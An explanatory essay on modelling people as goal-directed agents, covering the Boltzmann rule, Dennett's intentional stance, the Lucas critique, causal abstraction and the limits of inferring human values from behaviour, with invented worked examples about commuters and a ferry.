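# Modelling People as Goal-Directed Agents When the Model Is Known to Be Inexact

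## What it means to model a person as an agent

An agent model describes a person by beliefs, goals and a rule that turns these into actions. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers build such models to predict what people will do, and an AI system that has to work around people or help them needs some kind of model of them. The main alternative is a statistical, or black-box, model, which researchers fit to recorded behaviour without assuming any goals or beliefs. Psychologists have shown in some detail that people do not decide the way agent models describe, but researchers keep finding uses for these models.

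Suppose the council has shut the road that a colleague drives to work. Her travel record shows the same road every morning for three years, so it is little help in predicting how she will get in tomorrow. It is more useful to know that she wants to be in by nine, that she heard about the closure on the radio and that she lives near a station. Most people would guess that she will take the train, and that a detour by car is the next most likely option.

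### From beliefs and goals to an action

The usual way to write this guess down is as a Markov decision process, which *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) also uses. A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where she is, what time it is and whether the road is open. Her actions are the things she can do, which here are driving the usual road, driving the detour or catching the train. Transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and her action. The reward function represents what she wants by assigning numbers to outcomes or actions.

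A model of a real commuter also needs her beliefs, the probabilities she assigns to states and transitions, because she acts on those rather than on the true ones. The last piece is the planner, which turns her beliefs and reward function into a policy, the probability of each action in each state. The planner includes any mistakes she makes in planning. This split comes from work on inferring goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a policy as produced by a planning algorithm and a reward function together.

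To see how the parts combine, suppose her reward is −1 for every ten minutes of travel (all the numbers here are invented). The detour takes 50 minutes in light traffic and 70 in heavy, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She therefore expects it to take 60 minutes, which makes it worth −6 to her. The train takes 50 minutes and is worth −5, so a planner that makes no mistakes always picks the train. Now suppose she never heard the radio. She believes the usual road is open and takes 30 minutes, which makes it worth −3, so the same planner with the same goals chooses that road and she drives to the barrier.

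Actions also matter for what they make possible later. The standard formula for the value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), therefore adds two things:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

R is the immediate reward and γ is a discount factor, usually just below one, that gives later rewards less weight. If the colleague has to fetch her son by car at five, taking the train leaves her in a bad state that afternoon. If this is as bad for her as losing twenty minutes, and we ignore discounting over so short a wait, the train's value falls to −7 and the model predicts that she will take the detour.

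### The Boltzmann rule

Nobody picks the better option every single time, so most models put some randomness into the planner. The common choice is the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / sum over all options b of exp(β × Q(b))

β is the rationality parameter. Go back to the morning with no school run, when the train is worth −5 and the detour −6. With β at 1, the probability of the train is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With β at 3 it is about 95%. At zero she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows without limit she becomes a perfect chooser. Only the gap between the values counts, multiplied by β, so β means nothing until the modeller fixes the units of reward. Had the reward been minus one per minute, a β of 0.1 would have given the same 73%.

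*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann rule from a person who settles for good enough. The derivation assumes only that her average reward falls short of the best available by a certain margin. Among the distributions over her options that fit this assumption, it picks the most spread-out one, because that one adds no further assumptions. β falls as the margin grows. For the colleague, a β of 1 means losing 2.7 minutes a day on average compared with always taking the train.

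Pitis derives the same formula from axioms. The main one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that how strongly someone favours the train over the detour not depend on the other options. These arguments support the rule as a tidy default, but they are not based on observations of people. Pitis states that the axioms concern how an agent should choose, whereas R. Duncan Luce, who introduced the independence axiom in 1959, wanted to describe human choice.

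Pitis grants that the axiom fails when options resemble one another. Suppose a second company starts running an identical train at the same minute. Under the Boltzmann rule, she now has two options worth −5 and one worth −6, so the probability that she goes by rail rises from 73% to 84%, although nothing she could care about has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, in which people choose the best option after a random disturbance to each value, as another plausible account of noisy choice.

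Researchers also disagree about which values belong in the formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version called noisy optimality, in which the values assume that the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. Pitis's version adds a bonus to a state for every real choice it leaves open, because it treats the freedom to choose as valuable. With β at 1, having both the train and the detour available is worth −4.69, slightly better than having the train alone.

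Neither version describes learning. The colleague might sensibly drive the detour once to find out how long it takes, but the rule would treat the trip as a lapse. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore adds a separate assumption, that the person's estimates of reward approach the truth over time.

### Three ways to predict one system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of why anyone would describe a physical thing in terms of beliefs and goals. His example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) was a chess-playing computer. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical energy through the machine to the printed move. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except for breakdowns such as the computer being unplugged. Someone who takes the design stance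 reads the program and assumes that every part works as designed. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer has certain information and the goals of chess, then works out the best move.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was to take the intentional stance. He regarded the choice of stance as practical, since someone repairing a computer has good reason to take the physical stance towards it, while someone redesigning the same computer would take the design stance.

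In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described how to apply the method to people. The predictor treats the person as a rational agent, works out what she ought to believe, given where she has been and what matters to her, and then what she ought to want. The prediction is that she will do what serves those wants in light of those beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as the evidence requires. β is a crude measure of that downward revision. In the 1971 paper, Dennett had also noticed that people revise in a particular order. If the colleague turns up at the barrier, they first suppose that she can't have heard about the closure, and they doubt her reasoning only much later.

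People can use the recipe to predict a great deal from very little information. Dennett imagines overhearing one side of a phone call. A woman learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Any listener can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian physicist who tracked every particle could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate how the car brakes at every junction.

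The recipe gives only coarse predictions, though. Dennett concedes that it can predict that a stock trader won't buy utilities today, but not exactly what the trader will buy. He also concedes that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. His claim that the strategy works with people "almost all the time" rests on familiar examples, not on a measured success rate.

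### What the model is for

One person can have several such descriptions. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how machines might learn human values, wrote in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) that which agent an observer sees in a person depends partly on what the observer wants from the model. Elsewhere, Steiner sorts these purposes into four. He starts from the idea that the most accurate description of a human would be about atoms, but that an observer couldn't use it because nobody can work out the state of a person's atoms by watching her.

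The most obvious purpose of modelling a person is prediction, and even then the best model depends on the question. Predicting whether someone will laugh at a joke calls for a different model than predicting whether she will finish her antibiotics. A second purpose is to produce good actions. Economists often use an idealised chooser this way, and people value a language model more for the text it writes than for how well it predicts writers. A third is to match everyday talk, so that something in the model is recognisable as the person's "values". The last is to understand cognition, and a model can help with this by guiding thought even if nobody can run it. Steiner concludes that no model can be best for all four, and that much confusion comes from judging a model built for one purpose by the standards of another.

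For an AI system that deals with people, these purposes reduce to three tasks: predicting people, planning around them, and learning what they want. Planning combines prediction with choosing good actions, because the system has to compare its options by how people would respond to each. Learning what people want requires something in the model to correspond to the everyday notion of a person's values. Understanding cognition is a different kind of task, but it supplies much of the evidence about where the models go wrong.

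Even in the commuting case, whether the reason for someone's behaviour matters depends on the task. Say the colleague drives the detour all week although the train is faster. Perhaps she dislikes trains, or perhaps she wrongly believes that the journey takes 70 minutes. Either explanation is enough to predict next week's commute. The difference matters for a scheduling assistant that plans around her and could send her the new timetable, since a timetable changes nothing for someone who dislikes trains. Learning what she wants requires even more care. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour under an assumed planner, could produce a reward function that represents her mistaken belief as a dislike of trains. A system that booked her travel on that basis would keep her off trains she would have been glad to take.

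### Where people depart from the model

Three findings from psychology show the mismatch. First, people's choices shift with wording. In the 42-country *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66% of respondents chose a disease programme with a certain outcome when it was described in terms of lives saved, but 37% chose it when it was described in terms of deaths. Second, preferences reverse over time. Many people would rather have 110 pounds in a year and a day than 100 pounds in a year, but would take 100 pounds today over 110 tomorrow. Third, habits outlast their purpose. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* discusses a well-known experiment in which people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it there stopped.

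Adding noise to the Boltzmann model does not make it fit framing effects or reversals over time. In the disease question, which *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* gives in full, 600 people are at risk, and "200 people will be saved" describes the same outcome as "400 people will die". A reward function over outcomes must give both the same value, so the Boltzmann rule predicts the same split under both wordings whatever β is. (The original study found an even wider gap between the wordings, 72% against 22%.) The model fails to predict reversals over time for a similar reason. The usual version, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes it, discounts by a fixed factor per step, so an extra day's wait reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whether the wait starts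 today or next year. Researchers call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the real process. Richer planners can account for some of these patterns, but they need more parameters and more assumptions.

Habits are the least clear of the three. In the strict sense, a habit is a reflex to a cue, regardless of consequences, so a colleague with such a habit might hear the radio bulletin and still end up at the barrier. But *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that the popcorn eaters may have had a goal after all, which was to have the full cinema experience, including stale popcorn. *The evaluation of devaluation* raises a related doubt about laboratory tests, in which some people classed as acting from habit still found the supposedly spoiled reward appealing. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy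 snacking habit strength* also considers a strict division between habit and goal unlikely in humans. The dispute also shows how easily a modeller can rescue an agent model by adding another goal, but the model predicts very little if this is always allowed.

In the discussion of jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that even if a description in terms of goals has matched a system's behaviour so far, that alone is no reason to expect it to match in circumstances nobody has yet observed. He was talking about AI systems, but the point applies to people too. jbkjr replied that such an expectation needs extra assumptions about how the system works inside. For people, psychologists have shown that the simplest of these assumptions are false. Yet a newly closed road is the kind of new circumstance in which someone would use an agent model. This raises the question of how anyone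 can rely on a model they know to be false in detail, and for which of the three tasks.

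## Why goals answer "what if" questions that records of behaviour cannot

A person's policy, the probability that she takes each action, depends both on what she wants and on her surroundings, such as which roads are open, how long they take and what she has heard about them. A record of her behaviour mixes the two influences, so when the surroundings change, an observer who has only the record can't tell which parts of her behaviour will stay the same.

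An agent model represents a person's goals separately from their surroundings. The modeller first looks for goals that would explain the person's behaviour in the old surroundings. When the surroundings change, the modeller describes the new ones, keeps the same reward function to represent the goals and runs the planner again. This produces a new policy without observations of the person in the new situation. The policy is right if the modeller found the right goals and the change did not alter them, but either condition can fail.

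### The bridge and the ferry

Suppose a woman walks across a river to work (the numbers are again invented). The bridge takes 4 minutes and the road takes 9. Over a year she takes the bridge 95 times in 100 and the road 5 times. Suppose also that she values only time, so that each minute costs her 1, and that she follows the Boltzmann rule. Because the bridge is five minutes faster, the rule makes the odds of bridge to road equal to exp(β × 5). Her actual odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so

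β = ln(19) / 5 ≈ 0.59 per minute

Now the bridge closes and a ferry opens, which takes 6 minutes. The ferry is three minutes faster than the road, so the model predicts

P(ferry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.59 × 3)) ≈ 0.85

Her past trips don't show whether she would take the ferry, because there was no ferry to take. The trip counts would be the same whether she liked boats or hated them. Someone using only those counts could rule out the bridge and predict that she will always take the road, since it is the only other route she has taken.

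The modeller can reuse the same β for other questions. If the ferry leaves only every twenty minutes, the average wait adds ten minutes to the trip, and the predicted share of ferry trips falls below 2%. If the bridge reopens while a ferry with no wait keeps running, the prediction is 73% bridge, 23% ferry and 4% road.

A regression of her choices on travel time would produce exactly the same numbers, but only because the statistician had assumed, as the goal model does, that travel time is what matters to her. With only two routes in the record, she could just as well be choosing by steepness or traffic noise. A researcher with data on thousands of walkers and hundreds of routes could estimate which features matter, and field tests would then be needed to compare the two approaches.

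Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour also rely on goals carrying over to new situations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In its example, the designers of a self-driving car work out from human driving what makes one action better than another, and can then compute a policy for the car without knowing the details of how any human drives. A reward function alone is not enough to predict a person, because a perfect planner with the walker's reward function would take the ferry every morning. The modeller also needs β, or some better account of her lapses, and has to assume that this carries over too.

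### If she liked the view

Suppose she cares about the view from the bridge as well as time, and the view is worth five minutes of walking to her. The bridge then beats the road by the equivalent of ten minutes, and the same 95% implies a β of only 0.29. Removing the bridge also removes the view, and the predicted share for the ferry is 71%, rather than the 85% predicted if she cares only about time. If she cares only about the view, the ferry and the road are equally good to her and the prediction is 50%.

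The problem gets worse if the road has the same view as the bridge and the ferry has a cabin without windows. The view then cancels out of her old choice, so β is still 0.59, but the ferry now loses the equivalent of five minutes against the road. The model predicts that she will take the ferry only 24% of the time.

All of these accounts fit the 95 and the 5, and another year of watching her cross the bridge wouldn't show which is right, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Asking her might help, as might watching her choose between a quick route and a pretty one. A wrong reward function is also harder to notice than a gap in the record. Anyone who looks up the ferry in the record finds nothing and knows to be careful, whereas a modeller with the wrong reward function gets a precise-looking 85% and no such warning.

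### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas made the same argument against the way economists used their forecasting models. The models described how the economy moves from one period to the next:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government controls, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put new values of x into the formula and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If the government changes how it sets x, the best decisions change, and so does θ. In this respect θ is like the walker's 95%, which describes her well as long as the bridge stays open.

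One of his examples is a consumer who spends a fixed fraction of her permanent income, the steady income worth as much as the uneven one she expects. An economist who watches her for years may find that her spending follows a weighted average of her present and past incomes. To use invented numbers, if she spends 80% of her permanent income and has a yearly discount factor of 0.95, her spending might be 42% of this year's income plus 19% of last year's, with the weight halving for each year further back.

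Now the government announces that it will pay her an extra £100 every year. She knows the money is permanent, so she raises her spending by £80 straight away. The economist's formula predicts a rise of £42 in the first year and £61 in the second, approaching £80 only gradually. If the government had instead announced a single payment of £100, she would have raised her spending by about £4 a year, but the formula would still have predicted £42 in the first year. An economist who knows why she spends what she does would predict both responses correctly.

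Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. An investment tax credit refunds part of what firms pay for new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a credit used against a slump is meant to work because firms expect it to end and so buy equipment sooner. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. In the extreme case of a credit that came often and never lasted, the effect would be about 7 times as large as their method implied. These figures are rough because Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would lower them somewhat.

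His third case was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which many governments hoped to exploit. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own goods before they know how prices in general have changed. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes the rise for higher demand for her own goods, and produces more. The data therefore show higher output when inflation is higher, and this pattern holds as long as average inflation stays the same. If the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

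Lucas thought that the models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to get better, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the equations to fit recent errors. But he argued that this success is no evidence about what will happen under a new policy. The same applies to any system that deals with people. A model can predict people well while their circumstances stay the same, yet be of no use for planning, because planning means comparing actions that would change those circumstances.

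Lucas proposed letting θ vary with the government's rule. Tastes and technology are most of what stays fixed in his account. He expected the number that represents people's willingness to shift work and production from one period to another to be reasonably stable over time, but he didn't test this. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes how to do something similar with existing economic models. It lets people's expectations respond to the new rule and applies the method to two models, including one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

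Goals can predict how people will respond to a change only if those people understand it. Lucas thought that nobody could forecast the response to a string of unannounced decisions that followed no pattern. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond must tell them what they plan to do. In the ferry example, 85% is a reasonable guess for the first morning if the operator puts up a timetable at the closed bridge, but it could be wrong for weeks if the walker has to find out about the ferry from a neighbour.

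Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon later found the method of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent open to Lucas's own critique. If people know that a government may rewrite its rules, they already allow for that under the old ones, so an economist who treats the change as a complete surprise is wrong about their beliefs. Grossman's answer was to model the government's policy as a choice too. Keynesian economists also disputed how much the critique mattered in practice. They looked for shifts in behaviour after past changes of policy, and questioned whether it explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

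### Predicting the result without the movements

Dennett argues in "True Believers" that even a physical model much more detailed than a record of behaviour could miss something that matters. His particle-tracking Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. They could still fail to see that countless other movements, including movements by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett compares this to failing to understand how an engine works because you don't realise that many different devices could serve as the spark plug.

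The Martians could answer any single "what if" question by changing the starting positions of the particles and calculating again. If the broker's phone were dead, they would find that he borrows the one on the next desk. But they would not know the reason so many of their calculations end in an order for 500 shares. A human observer, who can't do the calculations, needs that reason to make any prediction. People ignore this kind of detail every day without using the formal conditions for when it is safe to do so.

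Dennett therefore considers the coarseness of such predictions a strength, because it lets people chain them together. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. There is no record of anything like it, and nobody could in practice work out from physics what would follow. Yet Dennett can predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties pending investigations, that there would be a news conference, and that people would write letters to the editor about the editorials.

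A weak chess player can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat an opponent picked at random, although she can't predict his moves. If she could, she would play as well as he does. His past results support the same prediction, but she would make it even if the game started from a position he had never played, because she is relying on his skill and on what he wants. If he were playing a young child and wanted the child to enjoy the game, he would quite likely lose, even though his skill was the same.

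But a predictable result alone doesn't show that there is a goal. A ball in a pinball machine nearly always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though its path is unpredictable, but blocking the hole doesn't make it take another way down. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The walker fits this definition if she stops heading for the bridge once it no longer gets her to work, but a commuter who drives to the barrier out of pure reflex doesn't, at least on that morning.

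### When the change alters the goals

It is often reasonable to assume that goals stay fixed during a short closure, but a long closure can change them. Suppose the walker takes the ferry for six months, gets to know the crew and comes to enjoy the crossing enough to make up for four minutes of travel. When the bridge reopens, her old reward function predicts a 73% chance that she takes the bridge and a 23% chance that she takes the ferry. With her new tastes, the chances are 23% and 76%.

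Her goal may well have stayed the same, if she always wanted a pleasant journey and only learned that the ferry provides one. One can explain almost any change of taste this way, but to predict her choice from this goal, the modeller has to know in advance what she will find pleasant. In general, the more broadly a modeller describes a goal, the more stable it looks and the less it predicts. Dennett makes a related point about a lectern. One could describe it as an agent that wants above all to stay where it is, and its behaviour would never contradict the description, but the description is worthless because people chose the desire to fit what they already knew the lectern would do.

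Finding out what someone wants can also change it. Dennett observes that people often have to ask for things in more specific terms than they had in mind, and then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they asked for. If a travel assistant makes the walker name a favourite route, it may give her a preference she didn't have before. Some changes, such as taking an addictive drug, act on goals directly. Running the planner again with the old goals would then predict what the person would have done if her goals had stayed the same.

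Goals are still worth talking about despite these limits. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, defends beliefs and similar concepts against the demand that they have a precise meaning in every possible state of the world, and treats them as meaningful only within approximate theories. On that view, the walker's dislike of long journeys is a good basis for predicting what she will do if a bridge is closed, but a poor one for predicting her life after she has retired to the coast. The model doesn't specify the range of changes over which it holds, so someone has to judge from outside it whether a change is small enough. Larger changes make the modeller more dependent on the argument from stable goals, but they also make that argument less trustworthy.

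### How people judge one another

People seem to reason this way about each other. In *That was close!*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed participants a player who had ten steps to reach a star by a red or blue path, while doors on the paths opened and closed at random. After each round, 50 participants rated whether the player would have won on the other path. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the predictions of a planning model that took the shortest route, occasionally stalled, and met the doors as they had actually moved.

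Another 50 people rated whether the player had won or lost because of the path it took. Their answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings of what would have happened on the other path, but only 0.21 with a separate group's ratings, given before each round, of whether the player would win. So when people say that a choice caused a result, they seem to be comparing the result with what the other choice would have led to on that occasion, with the doors opening when they did.

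The evidence for simulation isn't conclusive. A simple formula that used only the result and the final position of the doors did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.90, and its typical error was smaller (12 points on a 100-point scale, against 16). However, the formula needed seven fitted numbers, while the ratings of the other path needed none. It also gave the same answer whether a door had opened early or too late, although participants' answers differed between the two cases.

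In a follow-up, *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, the same researchers added a second player, blue, who could push boxes to help or hinder the first player, red. They used one planning model both to simulate how red would have done without blue and to infer what blue was trying to do. Participants' own ratings of what would have happened without blue and of what blue intended together predicted how responsible they held blue, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 in two experiments. The correlations were 0.82 and 0.81 for the ratings of what would have happened without blue alone, and 0.48 and 0.45 for a formula based on visible features such as distance moved.

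The planning model was less accurate when red could anticipate blue. Its correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.95 to 0.80 for what would have happened, and from 0.97 to 0.72 for blue's intentions. In one of these rounds, blue walked up to a box as if to clear the way, red went over to wait, and blue left the box where it was. Many participants said red failed because blue had tricked it, even though blue had changed nothing in the maze.

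The players in these experiments are cartoons with obvious goals, and the experiments study how people judge others' actions rather than how those actions come about. A jury may assume that a driver weighed up her options when she actually turned left out of habit. But a system that plans around people also has to predict how they will blame and credit one another, and an agent model may predict those judgements accurately even when the judgements are wrong about the driver.

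## When the ignored detail does not matter, and when it does

An agent model leaves out nearly everything about a person, including neurons and, unless the modeller adds them, moods and memories. Whether these omissions matter depends on the question the model is used to answer. Researchers who study causal models have worked out a fairly exact condition for when such omissions don't matter.

### Maps and the questions they answer

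AI alignment theorist John Wentworth describes abstraction as throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it reliably. One of his examples in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* is a street map of New York. The map leaves out potholes, water mains and building fronts, but a visitor can still use it to find the distance from Times Square to the Met. She measures the gap between their symbols and uses the scale to convert it to miles. A builder who wants to dig up the road also needs a map of the water mains.

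On this view, whether a map is good depends on which questions it is meant to answer, and the answers needn't be perfect. Someone who hears that a friend is going to play tennis can predict a fair amount about the afternoon without knowing the racket, the court or the opponent, even though some games only roughly count as tennis. Wentworth regards the exact abstractions of mathematics as an unusual special case.

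For planning, Wentworth adds the condition that "what if" questions on the map must correspond to "what if" questions about the world. A map that leaves out its own effect on people can also become inaccurate when they read it. For example, if enough drivers follow a recommendation to take the quiet route, the route stops being quiet.

### Two routes to the same answer

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention sets some of the variables to chosen values and leaves the remaining equations as they were. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, used such models to state when a simple description and a detailed one agree. They need two translations. The first, τ, turns every state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and the second, ω,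 does the same for interventions. The simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_detailed after i) = P_simple after ω(i)

where P stands for the probabilities of the outcomes. Take heating a gas. On the left-hand side, someone changes the motion of every particle and then computes the temperature and pressure that result. On the right-hand side, she works with temperature and pressure from the start. The two routes have to end in the same place. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) describes this as interventions and transformations commuting, which means that their order makes no difference. Rubenstein and colleagues also require every intervention in the simple model to have at least one counterpart in the detailed one, so that nobody can reason about a change that has no physical meaning.

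Total cholesterol is an example of a summary that ignores a detail that matters. Researchers once treated it as an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some found that higher cholesterol made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. In a model that includes only the total, a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can count as the same intervention, yet they have opposite effects on the heart. More data on the total would not have resolved the conflicting results, because the total doesn't distinguish LDL from HDL.

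*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) opens by contrasting a model of a person's beliefs, desires and intentions with a model of her neurons, but its first worked example is an election. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A simple model that keeps only the three group totals and the winner gives the right answer to any question about the advertisements, as long as interventions on individual votes are not allowed. The simple model has no variable for voter 3's vote, so if someone bribes her, it isn't clear which change to a group total would represent the bribe.

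A summary is faithful only relative to a list of interventions that the modeller chooses. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that the shorter the list, the weaker the connection between the summary and the detailed model. If the only item on the list is to change nothing, a summary can count as faithful just by matching the observed data.

Beckers and Halpern also objected that the condition is too easy to pass because it compares only probabilities. Imagine a commuter who takes the train on half her mornings, at random, and a radio bulletin that always makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. She takes the train half the time whether or not she hears the bulletin. A simple model in which the bulletin has no effect therefore passes, although the bulletin changes what she does every time. The model would be fine for predicting how often she takes the train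 in a year, but wrong about whether she would have taken it last Tuesday if the radio had been off.

Their stricter versions compare the two models case by case, and derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states so that the modeller can't choose a convenient translation of interventions. In the version they expect to be most useful in practice, each variable in the simple model also summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. An agent model could meet this condition only if the brain processes behind a person's beliefs were separate from those behind her goals, which is far from clear.

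### How wrong an inexact model is

No model of a person is likely to pass an exact test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, therefore extends the theory to simple models that only approximate the detailed one. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), the extension also covers probabilistic models. The natural measure of error is the difference between the answer from summarising first and the answer from intervening first. Each allowed intervention has its own error, so the modeller also has to decide whether to report the largest error or some kind of average.

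For example, the walker whose bridge closed now chooses between a ferry that takes 6 minutes and a road that takes 9. The agent model counts only her total minutes, with β at 0.59. Suppose she actually minds a minute of waiting twice as much as any other minute (the numbers are invented). Neither of her old routes involved waiting, so her record contains no sign of this.

| Average wait for the ferry | Ferry share, agent model | Ferry share, actual | Gap |
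|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| 1 minute | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| 2 minutes | 64% | 36% | 29 points |
| 10 minutes | 2% | 0% | 2 points |

The average gap over these four timetables is about 11 points, but the worst is 29. The model does badly when the choice is close, and does well when the wait is so long that she would hardly ever take the ferry under either account. A ferry company choosing between a one-minute and a two-minute wait would be using the model where the table shows the largest gaps. As with cholesterol, the remedy is to count waiting separately, but that requires knowing that waiting is different.

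### Changes around a person and changes inside her

An agent model of people is most likely to keep predicting well when an intervention changes the world around them, as new prices, closed routes and fresh information do. The model can represent each of these changes directly. Closing a bridge removes an action, raising a fare changes an outcome, and a radio bulletin changes a belief. The rest of the model stays the same, which is right as long as the intervention leaves the rest of the person unchanged.

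Drugs and exhaustion act on the processes that the modeller has summarised, so they are more like bribing voter number 3. The modeller could represent a sleepless night by halving β, which lowers the walker's use of the open bridge from 95% to 81%. But perhaps tiredness makes her go her usual way without thinking, and the share rises towards 100%. Raising β would fit that. But it would also predict that, after the bridge closes, she picks the ferry more reliably when tired than when rested, whereas a tired person acting out of habit is more likely to walk to the closed bridge.

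Ignored detail can matter even when an intervention acts from outside the person. Wording, like a timetable, is external, but it can exploit a quirk in how a person decides. The two wordings of the disease question are two interventions in a detailed model of the person, but only one in an agent model whose rewards depend on outcomes. For the 42-country survey, the best single prediction is halfway between the two results, so it is off by 14.5 points for each wording. Any summary that treats two interventions as one has a worst error of at least half the difference between their effects.

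When an ignored detail matters, a modeller can add a variable for it. A variable for wording lets the model represent framing effects, and one for sleep lets it represent tiredness. But each added variable needs data to fit it and makes the model less like a short list of goals.

### Steiner's thermostat

Charlie Steiner takes this last point further, and uses it to argue against the hope that a machine could learn what people really want by assuming that they are agents. He begins with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one set point, and one output that turns the furnace on when the house is too cold. An observer could describe it as an agent that wants the house to be at the set point. But if somebody blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be at the set point.

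Steiner treats the thermostat's wanting as part of a convenient description, so he denies that either of these is what it really wants. In his view, anyone who knows all the physical facts and still asks which description is true has confused a feature of the model with a feature of the object. The observer can revise the description to cover blocked vents, but every revision makes it more mechanical. It ends up as something like a desire to raise the output when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial, and by then the observer may as well use physics instead.

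He then applies the argument to himself. In his distant ancestors' environment, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are available, he eats those, and the observer has to say instead that he wants things that taste good. With heroin in his brain, he would behave like someone who wants more heroin, and the observer would have to predict that from anatomy and chemistry.

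It is tempting to reply that he valued tasty food all along and that the Doritos merely brought this out. Steiner rejects that reading. He thinks that the fruit description failed because the surroundings had changed beyond the range in which it worked, and that the later descriptions work over a wider range without being any closer to his true values. There is no level of idealisation at which the true values are to be found. It follows that a programmer can't just tell a computer to assume that humans are agents and infer their values. (He suggests that the computer may have to learn from people how they describe one another.)

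Ignoring the detail does little harm to prediction or planning. Someone who knows that the vents are open can safely treat the thermostat as wanting a warm house. But ignoring the detail does harm the third task, learning what people want. A record of what a man ate before Doritos existed would fit both a desire for fruit and a desire for a certain taste, but these would lead a helpful machine to put different food in his kitchen.

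The thermostat example also makes the argument look simpler than it is. A person with a cold bedroom would look for the blocked vent, so a description in terms of goals still works for the person after a change that makes it fail for the thermostat. That is a good reason to use agent models more freely for people than for thermostats. However, heroin suggests that people's goals don't survive every change.

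### What Steiner's readers replied

One reader argued that Steiner couldn't even state his problem without assuming wants, because anyone who builds an AI wants something from it. The reader added that people who merely responded to stimuli would never write a book about control theory, so a model of humans that could predict its own invention would have to treat at least some of them as agents. Steiner asked about a microscopic simulation, which would reproduce everything people do without any notion of wanting. The reader agreed that this would work with enough computing power, but doubted that a human could use physics to predict the invention of physics, though an AI might.

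Steiner also suggested a model less demanding than a simulation, in which several psychological parts together fill the role that "wants" play in an agent model. It might reproduce everything people say about wanting even if no part stood for a want. If it worked well, it would count against the idea that the data single out agents. The reader replied that an observer would then have to play as well as Kasparov to predict that he would win, which an agent model doesn't require.

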